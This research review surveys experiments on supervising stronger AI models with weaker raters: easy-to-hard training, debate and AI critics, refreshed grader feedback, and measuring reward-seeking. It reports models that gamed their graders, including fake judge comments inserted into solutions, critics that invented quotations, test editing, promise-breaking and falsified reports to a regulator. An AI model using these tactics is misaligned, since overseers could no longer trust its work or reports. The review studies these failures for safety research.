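The most optimistic early evidence came from *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2024). The researchers tested models on hard questions after showing them correct answers to either easy or hard ones. The four sets of questions ranged from school science and arithmetic to university mathematics, physics and computer science. Easy examples usually produced 70% to 100% of the improvement that hard examples did, measured from the model's own score without examples. The weak-to-strong experiments measured recovery from a different baseline.

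The training used only about ten examples in a prompt or 160 in a training set. Hase and colleagues concluded that the examples mostly drew out knowledge the model already had. The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty between the training and test questions grew. On university science questions, American eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the improvement, and third-grade examples recovered 57%.

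On the university questions, training on easy examples gave better results than training on hard ones once 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong. If raters make many more mistakes on hard tasks, developers may get better results by asking them to label only easy ones.

The results were less encouraging in chess. OpenAI's team trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles. This raised the models' average score across all puzzles, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, or slightly worse.

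### A reward model for problems nobody has judged

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) came closer to RLHF. The researchers used MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, and treated levels 1 to 3 as easy. They trained a reward model on labels that marked each step of an easy solution as right or wrong. The reward model then scored a policy's attempts at problems of all levels, including levels 4 and 5, for which the researchers supplied no solutions.

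The table shows the share of problems that policies with 7 billion parameters solved. One set of training data had human step labels, and another had automatic ones. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and DPO trains on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Policy | Easy problems | Hard problems | All problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels, before reinforcement learning | 28.2% | 12.2% | 19.8% |
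| Human labels, after PPO | 45.4% | 14.9% | 29.4% |
| Automatic labels, before reinforcement learning | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| Automatic labels, after PPO | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| Automatic labels, after DPO | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

The best overall score was 34.0%, compared with the previous best of 33.0% for a model trained on all five levels, but most of the improvement came on easy problems. Judging from the figures, the test contained about 260 hard problems, so PPO added about seven correct solutions in one case and three in the other, which could be due to chance.

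After DPO, the policy solved about 11 fewer hard problems than at the start. When the researchers ran DPO on easy problems only, it solved about three more. The reward model's judgements of hard problems may therefore have done harm, although this is one comparison on a small test. The researchers chose which version of each policy to keep by checking its answers to validation problems against the true answers, which could have hidden a decline later in training.

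The reward model was more useful for choosing among finished answers. In a programming version of the experiment, Sun and colleagues trained a 34-billion-parameter model on introductory problems and tested it on harder, job-interview problems. It solved 6.0% of them with a single attempt, and 10.7% when a reward model trained on introductory problems picked the best of 16 attempts. The reward model's ability to judge answers therefore carried over to harder problems. Picking from 16 attempts gives a policy far less opportunity to exploit the reward model's mistakes than reinforcement learning does.

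### What later studies changed

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025), Kordi, Nayak and colleagues challenged the optimistic results. They ranked questions from six benchmarks by how thousands of language models had done on them, then split each benchmark into ten groups of increasing difficulty. They trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Improvements shrank as the difference in difficulty grew, and training on a distant group sometimes left a model worse than before.

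The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade and the number of reasoning steps. Kordi and colleagues found that such measures are often poor guides to what is difficult for a model. The number of steps had a correlation of 0.49 with difficulty for models on one mathematics benchmark and −0.08 on another. Some of the "hard" questions in the earlier study may therefore have been barely harder for the model than the easy ones.

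In training on human ratings, though, how hard a task is for people determines whether raters can judge it. If a task is hard for people but not for the model, feedback on easy tasks may carry over to it well. The later study gives more reason to worry about tasks that are hard for both. An experiment on raters should record both kinds of difficulty.

Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested whether a model learns the right concept from easy examples. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, on a language model's internal activity as the model judged statements about which of two numbers was larger, then applied the probe to other kinds of statement. On political claims from a fact-checking website, the probe's outputs matched the claims' political leaning better than their accuracy,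 even though the researchers had asked the model about accuracy. In a mathematics test, they added a character who agreed with one of two solutions, and the accuracy of most of the methods they tried, including several that used no labels, fell by more than 10 points.

The probe did better at telling malicious computer commands from safe ones, scoring 0.87 with a 70-billion-parameter model but only 0.67 with an 8-billion-parameter one (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Canavan and colleagues didn't test fine-tuning, so their results don't directly contradict those of Hase and colleagues. But the problem they reveal applies to ratings too, because feedback on easy tasks, where raters are usually right, can't teach a model to prefer the correct answer to the one that raters believe.

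### Weak models as critics

A weak model may be able to give useful advice on work that it can't label reliably. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. The criticism could be as general as a suggestion to check a missing condition.

On IFEval, a test of following instructions, accuracy rose from 61.6% to 72.1%, but on difficult science questions it rose only from 50.5% to 52.0%. Some of the gain may have come from revision itself, because the comparison run allowed the strong model more attempts but never asked it to revise an answer without advice. The researchers also reused critiques that had turned a correct answer into a wrong one, when they could find them. Even with these bad critiques, at least one revised answer was right 88% of the time with 16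 attempts per IFEval question, compared with 78% without criticism or revision.

Jin and colleagues then trained strong models to give the same answers without advice that they would give with it. Accuracy on IFEval rose from 61.6% to a peak of 68.7%. On a set of 121 science questions, a smaller model's accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7% but fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

These results don't show that a strong model can learn past a weak supervisor's errors. The researchers kept a critique for training only if it was relevant and the revised answer was correct, and checking against the correct answers removed much of the misleading advice. They also didn't report training the strong model on the weak model's own labels, which would have shown whether criticism works better than those labels. On tasks where nobody knows the answer, developers would need another way to separate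 good advice from bad.

### The failures each design can detect

| Design | Failures it can detect | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Training on a weak model's labels | A stall, or a fall in correctness if researchers also test the model before training | More convincing errors, because the supervisor never judges the trained model's answers |
| Reinforcement learning on a faulty answer key | A stall or a fall in correctness | More convincing errors, because explanations don't affect the reward |
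| Correct labels on easy tasks | A stall or a fall in correctness on harder tasks | The effect of raters' mistakes |
| A reward model trained on easy tasks that scores hard ones | A stall, a fall in correctness, and more convincing errors if researchers track which wrong answers it accepts | Errors that would mislead people but not the reward model |
| Weak critics filtered by correct answers | Advice that stops helping as training continues | The effect of rewarding wrong work |

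None of these designs alone can detect a model that behaves well only on tasks that someone checks. Even if ground-truth training shows that a model can learn the hard tasks, much worse performance on them after training on easy tasks could mean either that the training didn't carry over or that the model treats unchecked tasks differently.

*Super(ficial)-alignment* (2025), cited by Jin and colleagues, documented strong models that satisfied a weak supervisor on subjects the supervisor knew but remained misaligned on subjects it didn't. To investigate the cause, researchers could first test whether a model can tell which questions its supervisor can check. They could then give the model equally difficult questions with different cues about whether the supervisor can check them. If accuracy changed with the cue, a failure to generalise from easy to hard tasks could not fully explain the misalignment.

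## Giving the raters critics, debates and fresh feedback

A critic can help both the rater and the policy. If a second AI points to a suspicious step in a solution, the rater only needs to check that step.

To find out why training on human ratings fails, an experiment needs a run in which the raters get this kind of help. Suppose a policy reaches 90% correctness when trained on ground truth, 60% when trained on ratings from unaided raters, and 85% when the same raters have a critic. The policy, tasks and training algorithm are the same in all three runs, so most of the 30-point shortfall with unaided raters must come from their judgement. If the critic makes no difference, the cause is less clear, because the critic may have been useless or the raters may have ignored it.

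If RLHF succeeded with a critic on tasks where plain RLHF had failed, that would show that the amended method works on those tasks, not that RLHF itself scales. The predictions that RLHF would break down and that developers would repair it in time could both be right.

### Two sides and a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way for a weak judge to supervise stronger AI. Two copies of a model argue for different answers, and the judge picks a winner. They hoped that false claims would be harder to defend than true ones against an equally able opponent looking for flaws.

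Arnesen and colleagues were the first to show that training models to debate can make a judge more accurate. Their debaters, based on Llama 3 8B, could read a story from QuALITY. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, saw only the passages they quoted. One debater defended the right answer and the other the most tempting wrong one. As training made the debaters better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not produce a similar gain.

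Most of the benefit of debate seems to have come from showing the judge both sides, and little from the debaters' replies to each other. On average, the judge was right 68% of the time after reading one side, 75% after reading arguments for both answers from models that never saw each other's work, and 77% after a debate.

### Training with a critic

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, let the policy choose its own answers instead of assigning it a side to defend. RLAIF, reinforcement learning from AI feedback, is RLHF with an AI judge in place of human raters. The Google DeepMind researchers used problems like those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for school students. The policy was a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed the same throughout.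 The researchers compared three rewards:

1. Judge alone. The policy reasons in private, then writes a solution. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. If six votes are favourable, the reward is 0.75.
2. Judge with a critic. The same model, in a second role, writes a short critique before the judge votes. The solver earns the share of favourable votes and the critic earns the rest, which would be 0.25 in this case. Training improves the model in both roles.
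3. Ground-truth training. Neither the policy nor the judge sees the correct answers in the other two runs.

On its own, the judge solved 66.7% of the test problems. The policy started slightly below that level and soon passed it, which created the competence gap.

| Reward | Peak accuracy | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Accuracy fell while the reward kept rising |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% | Accuracy stayed near its peak |
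| Ground-truth training | 77.3% | Accuracy levelled off |

With the judge alone, the Matthews correlation between its verdicts and the truth fell steadily. With the critic, it remained stable for much longer. Kenton and colleagues calculated how much of the performance gap the critic recovered from the unrounded peaks:

$$\frac{74.74-72.63}{77.30-72.63}=\frac{2.11}{4.67}\approx 45\%$$

This calculation starts from the best result with the judge alone, so it leaves out what that judge taught the policy. If the policy's accuracy before training was 65%, for example, training with the judge alone closed about 62% of the gap to ground-truth training, and training with the judge and a critic closed about 79%. The weak judge was therefore quite useful before it became harmful, and its policy even became better than the judge at solving the problems. But a developer without the answers couldn't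 have known when to stop training, so the later decline matters more than the two-point difference between the peaks.

The figure of 45% is also uncertain. It comes from three runs with the judge alone, four with a critic and only one with ground-truth training. If the true peak of ground-truth training was at the lower bound of the researchers' 95% interval (75.85%), the critic would have recovered 66% of the gap. The researchers put the probability that the critic raised the peak at 99.87%, but they warn that this is overconfident because they treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent.

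Slower changes to the policy might also explain the stable accuracy, since they could postpone a decline. The policy changed more slowly in the runs with a critic because the researchers used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only half of each batch taught the model to solve problems. To check whether the solver and critic were still improving, the researchers matched solvers with critics from slightly earlier and later in training. Neither role clearly improved after about 40% of the steps, which suggests that the critic did more than delay the decline. A run with the judge alone at the lower learning rate would test this more directly.

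### What the solver and the critic learned

With the judge alone, the policy learned tricks that few people would fall for. It inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic into its solutions. About 90% of solutions contained such comments by 30% of the way through training, and almost all did by 60%. The policy also used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. The experiment is good evidence that a policy will find the weaknesses of an AI judge, but much poorer evidence about human raters.

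The tricks also carried over to new problems more easily than the mathematics did. Under ground-truth training, the reward was much higher on the training problems than on new ones, but the gap was smaller when the judge supplied the reward. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a judge's weaknesses are similar across questions, whereas mathematical skills are more specific. This counts against the hope that a model will learn to answer correctly because doing so is a simpler rule than giving answers its raters accept.

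The policy trained with a critic did not develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped, but also to quibble over wording, such as whether a problem meant real or complex numbers. It was instructed to confirm correct solutions, and early in training it often did. By the end it rarely conceded anything, because it earned reward only when the judge voted against the solution.

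A critic that fools the judge can do as much damage as a solver that fools the judge. In early runs without a word limit, the critiques grew longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long texts. Accuracy then collapsed, as Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a blog post with the same title as the paper. Limits of 50, 100 or 150 words prevented this. But a subtle mistake may take more than 150 words to explain, so the limit could also suppress the critic's most useful arguments.

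Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't need the critic to be honest. They compare it to a lawyer who argues a case as strongly as possible whether or not the client is innocent. Developers would discard the critiques after training and keep only the solver's first answer, so a dishonest critique does no harm if it leads the solver to write better solutions. They admit that the critic fell short of this ideal. Its critiques contained bold type, capitals and demands that the judge reject solutions for some "catastrophic, irrefutable flaw".

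### Weaker judges and other changes

Kenton and colleagues tested whether a weaker rater benefits more from help by stopping the judge from reasoning before it answered and limiting its verdicts to fewer than fifty words. The policy then exploited the judge sooner, and a critic gave less protection. Adding a rebuttal, in which the solver replied to the critique before the judge voted, helped further, although it did not help the normal judge. With both a critique and a rebuttal, the policy trained with the weakened judge was almost as accurate as the one trained with the normal judge and a critique alone.

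The extra rebuttal round did not make the debate more honest or civil. The critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that solutions had misread the problem, and the solver responded with accusations and text in capital letters. Yet the judge focused more on the mathematics than it did without a rebuttal. More help can apparently make up for a less able rater, at least when the difference in ability is as modest as it was between these two judges.

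The researchers also told the policy to give wrong answers on purpose. Training overrode the instruction. Accuracy started much lower but rose to a similar peak, with or without a critic, probably because solving the problem was an easier way to win votes than defending a deliberate mistake. The researchers consider this a fairly mild test and have not tried debate on a model that learned to misbehave during earlier training.

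Two changes that involved no critic made the results worse. In the first, the judge chose between two solutions to the same problem, as raters do in standard RLHF. The policy exploited this judge faster than one that assessed solutions one at a time, because the judge's choices depended on things other than correctness. This preliminary run had no separate test problems, but it gives little support to the idea that comparisons are harder to exploit than grades. In the second, the policy had to write its solutions in short numbered steps, and its accuracy peaked lower and eventually fell further.

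A critic may also be able to tell whether a solution is correct without being able to convince the judge. Kenton and colleagues used the true answers to train a critic to classify solutions as correct or incorrect, and it learned reasonably well. When they instead rewarded the critic for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved only slowly. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from, or that critiques too rarely changed them. If so, a better critic alone might not close the remaining gap to ground-truth training.

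### Better answers from worse verdicts

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a concurrent experiment in which the critic did learn to exploit the judge. The other team weakened the policy, Qwen3-30B, by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, and Kenton and colleagues think this was because it had already mastered most of the mathematics benchmark. During training, the critic began attacking every solution harshly, and the judge, Llama-3.1-8B, rejected more and more correct ones. In some debates, the critic first agreed with the solution and then attacked it in its last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The policy's accuracy still rose, and with this judge it rose more than it did without a critic, although the comparison used only one run of each method.

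Answers can improve while verdicts get worse because correct answers only have to earn more reward on average than wrong ones. Suppose a policy is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct solutions and 60% of its wrong ones. The judge's verdicts are then right 80% of the time. If the critic's attacks reduce the two acceptance rates to 40% and 10%, the verdicts are right only half the time, but a correct solution still earns 0.3 more than a wrong one on average.

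In this example, approval falls from 84% to 34%, far below correctness. That would be an encouraging sign for the generalisation claim if the raters had no critic, but here it may only mean that the critiques lead raters to reject correct answers. The experimenter should therefore also have raters judge a sample of the outputs without seeing the critiques.

### When a critic improves the verdict

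Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, investigated what a judge needs in order to benefit from a critic. They didn't train any models. A strong model answered a question, a critic using the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged it. For comparison, they had the strong model defend its own answer without a critic. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles about patterns in coloured grids. They later added mathematics in Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post that also reports how the critic changed the judge's balanced accuracy:

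| Strong model and judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Grid puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Grid puzzles | +13.1 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.3 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Mathematics | +6.3 points |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Programming | +1.1 points, possibly chance |
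| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b | Mathematics | +5.8 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.7 points, possibly chance |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Mathematics | +2.3 points, possibly chance |

In the original experiments on programming and puzzles, the critic helped when two conditions held. It had to be better than the judge at telling correct answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. With gpt-oss-20b as the judge on programming, neither condition held. When it reached a correct verdict, it had checked the answer itself 82% of the time without a critic but only 31% of the time with one.

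Where the critic helped in those experiments, the false positive rate fell by 7 to 10 points, while the judges rejected about as many correct answers as before. For training, reducing false positives is more valuable than reducing false negatives. Reading more text doesn't fully explain the gain, because on programming with the larger Qwen models, two models that each defended an answer did not help the judge as much as one critic did.

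Even the judges that improved may have deferred to the critic. With the larger Qwen models, the judge's recall, the share of relevant cases it identified, was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The critic is more likely to be wrong on hard questions, which explains part of the difference, but Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge mostly accepted the critic's conclusions without checking them. If so, the result depends on the critic's competence instead of the judge's. One commenter also objected that a critic free to agree with the answer is just part of a more elaborate grader, not an opponent.

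### Is it necessary to train the critic?

Elasky and colleagues tested answers that nobody had optimised to please the judge. The research group Arcadia Alignment added optimisation in 2026, but used best-of-$n$ selection as a stand-in for training. For each of 28 questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 answers and 50 critiques of each answer, and a weaker judge scored every combination. In the ideal form of this game, the solver picks the answer that survives the most damaging critique:

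$$\max_a \min_c J(a,c)$$

Here $J(a,c)$ is the judge's confidence in answer $a$ after reading critique $c$. Choosing from more answers makes the solver stronger, and choosing from more critiques makes the critic stronger, so the group could vary their strengths separately.

Choosing answers by the judge's score alone raised approval but lowered accuracy on programming problems and on proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. On grid puzzles, it raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding an ordinary critique reversed the loss of accuracy on programming and Lean, but selecting the most effective of ten critiques made almost no further difference. A rebuttal helped on programming and puzzles but made results worse on Lean. On programming and puzzles, the benefits were larger than those from an equivalent amount of extra thinking by the solver, but on Lean the extra thinking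 helped more.

These results suggest that a fixed critic is enough, but Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that fixed critics were no better than the judge alone. The findings may be compatible. During training, a policy can learn a trick on one problem, such as a way to defeat a particular critic, and use it on all the others. Best-of-$n$ selection treats each question separately and can only choose among answers the model already gives, a limitation that Arcadia Alignment acknowledges. An experiment that trains policies should compare a fixed critic with one that trains alongside the policy.

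Training both sides can also fail altogether. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) used a 1-billion-parameter model for a more elaborate debate, in which one side breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. The models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into exchanges that conveyed no information. A model this small may be unable to debate well, though Guan and Hou argue that size isn't the whole explanation.

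### Help that misleads people

All of these experiments used AI judges, and people may respond to help differently. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) describes two cases in which three unassisted raters all reached the right verdict and three AI-assisted raters all reached the wrong one. In one case, the assisted raters were also less confident than the unassisted ones, so the help had changed their answers without convincing them. These two selected examples show that assistance may introduce errors as well as remove them, but they can't show how often this happens.

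Assistance may be least reliable where developers most want human judgement. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI was less confident, and an AI assistant offered them its analysis. The assistant was less accurate than people on these claims, so its verdicts could have misled them, although the web pages it quoted might still have helped. Experimenters should measure $t$ and $f$ with and without assistance before training begins. Otherwise, they may not know whether the assistant or the raters caused a failure in the assisted run.

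### Renewing the feedback

Critics and debates help a judge assess one output at a time. Developers can also correct the judge itself whenever the policy begins to exploit it. Ye and Benton (2026) tested this in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, using two tasks with no answer key. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in alignment research. In each task, a copy of the model being trained served as a weak grader. A much more capable model, from Anthropic's Claude Opus series, stood in for an expert whose time is scarce.

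Training directly on the expert's scores raised them by 39 points out of 100 for stories and 18 for research plans, but it required on the order of 100,000 expert assessments. Training on the weak grader alone recovered 8% of the gain for stories and 39% for plans, or about 3 and 7 points. These figures overstate what the weak grader can achieve alone, because Ye and Benton used the expert to find the point in training before the policy's quality began to fall.

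Their most successful method kept the weak grader up to date:

1. Fine-tune the weak grader on the expert's written assessments of the starting model's work.
2. Train the policy on the weak grader's scores for a few hundred steps.
3. Have the expert write assessments of the policy's latest work.
4. Fine-tune the grader on these assessments and return to the second step.

For stories, this recovered about 80% of the gain with up to 20 times fewer expert assessments than direct training, and all of the gain with 3 times fewer. For research plans, it recovered all of the gain with 10 times fewer. Ye and Benton also tried adding the expert's advice to the grader's instructions without changing the model. That recovered at most about 35% of the gain on either task, which was no better than the unaided grader did on research plans.

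When a grader for stories learned only from the expert's scores, without written reasons, the policy over-optimised within 200 steps of every update. Written feedback worked as well without scores as with them. Unlike a score, a comment identifies what the expert disliked in a story, so the grader can look for the same fault in other stories.

Ye and Benton derive an approximate rule for when a weak grader is useful:

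$$\Delta J_{\text{expert}} \approx \eta\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\text{expert}}\,A_{\text{weak}}\right]$$

The left side is the change in the policy's average score from the expert after a small training step of size $\eta$. On the right, $R_{\text{expert}}$ is the expert's score for an output, and $A_{\text{weak}}$ is how far the weak grader's score for that output is above its average score for the same prompt. The expert's score should therefore rise as long as both graders tend to prefer the same outputs. This agreement declined during training, so the weak grader needed new feedback on the policy's current work. The rule also doesn't always hold, since the expert's score sometimes fell while the graders still partly agreed.

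Each method was run once or twice, and quality was measured by the expert model's score. A policy that learned to exploit the expert, as one did with Liu and colleagues' gold judge, would therefore have looked like a success. When Ye and Benton trained directly on the expert's scores for too long, the policy's outputs became repetitive, and the researchers had to use their own judgment about when to stop.

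The method also depends on experts who can judge the work. It addresses the problem Ye and Benton set out to study, where experts could assess any single output but don't have time to assess them all. If the experts can't tell a sound research plan from a persuasive bad one, each round of feedback will train the grader to repeat their mistakes.

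## What tests with known answers leave out

An answer key can show that a policy's answers are right, but not why the policy gives them. Wherever the marking is accurate, a policy that aims only to be marked correct gives the same answers as one that aims to be correct. Answer keys also don't exist for much of the work people want from AI. Most of the experiments so far imitate paid annotators, although companies also train on ratings from their products' users.

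### Right answers for the wrong reason

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research found a way to separate the two motives. They studied reward-seeking, in which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. The grader here is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. If a model follows its grader, its behaviour should change when its beliefs about the grader change, even if users still want the same thing.

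Stating the grader's preference in a prompt doesn't work well, because a capable model may recognise the test. In one case, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 recognised it and submitted the code that users preferred. The researchers instead fine-tuned models on thousands of invented memos, news articles and papers that described the preference as fact. These documents described only what the grader rewarded, not how AI models behaved, so a model couldn't copy the behaviour from them.

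Changing one belief at a time also failed. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law required a certain coding style, and concluded that the leadership must want it too. The final design therefore sets two authorities against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, and that users prefer ordinary loops. A second copy learns the reverse. The measure is the difference in how often the two copies write comprehensions:

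$$\text{gap} = P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{grader prefers them}) - P(\text{comprehension} \mid \text{users prefer them})$$

A positive gap means that the model follows the grader's preference, and a negative gap means that it follows the users' preference. Neither style is better, so skill shouldn't affect the result. The researchers converted the rates to log-odds before combining results across styles, because a rate already near 0% or 100% can't move much further in that direction.

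The researchers checked the method on three versions of OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, each trained to please a different authority: the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right authority every time. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader. The researchers attribute this to that version's training, but the result is a reason to trust changes in the gap more than its exact value.

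They then tested four stages of a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3 that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law at later stages. Its choices in conflicts that didn't involve the grader changed much less, so it hadn't simply become more responsive to every authority. The increase was clear on two of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

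The researchers also tested honesty for the earliest and latest stages. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping that promise and finishing the job. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing no matter what while OpenAI's leadership demands honesty, and the other had learned the opposite.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
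|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A model might hold the right-hand belief during an ordinary honesty test. Under that belief, the late model broke its promise less often than the early one, so the test would have rated it more honest. Only the results under the other belief show how much its honesty depended on the grader. A second task, in which the model could falsify reports to a regulator, showed the same pattern.

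The experiment is strong evidence about those stages of o3 but weaker evidence about RLHF, because it covers one run, mostly short programming tasks, and training aimed at capabilities instead of human approval. However, the researchers found that learning to cheat automatic checks had a similar effect. Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, supplied two models that had learned to edit the tests used to check their code. On short Python tasks, the average gap in favour of the grader was 86 points for the version of gpt-oss-120b that had learned to do this and 33 for the original model. For Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the gap was 15 points for the version that had learned to cheat and 2 for the original.

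In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) made the first reported attempt to repeat the o3 result on an open model, using versions of Olmo 3 from before and after RLVR, and didn't find the effect. Olmo may not have become a reward-seeker, or the documents may not have changed its beliefs enough. Højmark and colleagues had warned about this ambiguity because they had to revise their documents many times before the method worked reliably.

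The choice of model may matter too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports unexpected difficulty getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning on about 750 coding problems. The researchers suspect that the Qwen 3 models they used don't readily carry a habit of cheating from one problem to another. OpenAI's gpt-oss models carried the habit over much more easily in fine-tuning experiments.

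### Why varied training may favour reward-seeking

In Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), Teun van der Weij and colleagues introduce a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. They predict that, with a fixed amount of computing power, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

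The basic idea resembles natural selection. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, a formula from evolutionary biology, to language models. In its simplest form, the change in the average level of a trait is

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \frac{\operatorname{Cov}(w, z)}{\bar{w}}$$

where $z$ is an output's level of the trait, $w$ is how strongly selection favours that output, and bars mark averages. As an invented example, let 20% of a policy's outputs begin by considering what the grader wants. These earn a reward 60% of the time, and the rest 50%. If outputs become more common in proportion to their reward, the share that considers the grader rises from 20% to 23% in one round.

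Training can make a trait more common even if the trait doesn't affect the reward. In a toy experiment in *Trait Hitchhiking*, the reward depended only on the quality of an action, but a separate trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and rarer when it was negatively correlated. A trait can't spread if it never appears in any output.

Variety matters because it reduces the training that each narrow trick receives. In 10,000 attempts at one kind of task, a policy has 10,000 chances to learn a trick that works only there. If the same attempts are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task, the policy has only 100 chances to learn each local trick. It still has 10,000 chances to learn a habit of working out what the grader rewards, provided that what it learns in one environment carries over to the others. The toy model in *Physics of RL* supports the prediction that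 enough variety can make reward-seeking reasoning dominate by the end of training, even if it is very rare at the start.

But doing the task as intended also works everywhere. Where graders reward exactly what developers want, it earns as much as reward-seeking, so variety alone does not favour either. Reward-seeking gains an advantage when graders make mistakes, because a policy that follows the grader can adapt to each mistake. The prediction is therefore most worrying for training with weak raters, though it is not certain even there. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes reward-seeking as one of a family of simple motives that training may favour, and says it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

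Van der Weij and colleagues predict that training on a wider variety of tasks produces more reward-seeking. If they are right, experiments that train a policy only on school mathematics or only on stories may underestimate how much reward-seeking results from commercial training. An experiment could test the prediction by increasing the number of different tasks while keeping the raters and the total amount of training fixed.

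### Work with no agreed answer

People have to rate research plans, policy advice and long projects well before they can see the results, and some results never become visible. For example, a city that adopts one housing policy won't learn what a different one would have done. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* includes a related criticism that most tests of AI research ability cover narrow tasks where success is easy to verify.

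Experimenters can sometimes get around this by using a result that people know but the policy doesn't. For example, they could ask the policy to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that it hasn't seen.

An experimenter could compare how persuasive a policy's write-up is with how good its work is. Reviewers would read only the write-up and estimate what share of the human method's gain the policy achieved, and the experimenter would then measure the real share. If the reviewers estimated 50% and the real share was 20%, the write-up would have led them to overestimate by 30 percentage points. If training on reviewers' approval raised their estimate to 70% while the real share stayed at 20%, the policy would have learned to write more persuasively without improving its work.

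Such tasks go out of date once newer models have learned about the human method, because a good result may then come from memory.

Unpublished research avoids this problem. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports two case studies in which agents worked on questions from papers that had not yet come out. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the researchers who had written the papers rejected both results. These researchers are unusually well-informed judges because they have spent months on the same question. However, they may undervalue approaches that differ from their own, so experimenters would want to check their verdicts against outside experts.

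A research plan has no result until somebody carries it out, and people normally carry out only the plans they approve, so they don't learn how the rejected plans would have turned out. Suppose reviewers approve 40 of 100 plans, and 12 of the 40 succeed, a success rate of 30%. If 18 of the 60 rejected plans would also have succeeded, the rate is the same, and the reviewers did no better than chance at picking successful plans. The experimenter can find this out only by also carrying out a random sample of the rejected plans.

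A researcher testing policy advice can at least score the predictions it contains. A recommendation to raise bus fares might include forecasts of passenger numbers and revenue, which she can later compare with the actual figures. Good forecasts don't prove that the recommendation was wise, because that also depends on what the city values. For long projects, she can keep reviewers' ratings of each progress report and check later whether the highly rated projects were the ones that worked. All of these methods are slow, and none is as conclusive as an answer key.

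### Ratings from users

Companies can collect ratings from users almost for free, usually as a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Unlike hired annotators, users rate answers to their own questions, often want support for something they have already decided, and may give a rating long before they see the consequences. They also reveal a lot about themselves. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that a model usually knows nothing about the annotator who will judge it, so it can only learn tricks that work on annotators in general. In a conversation with a user, it can adapt its tricks to that person.

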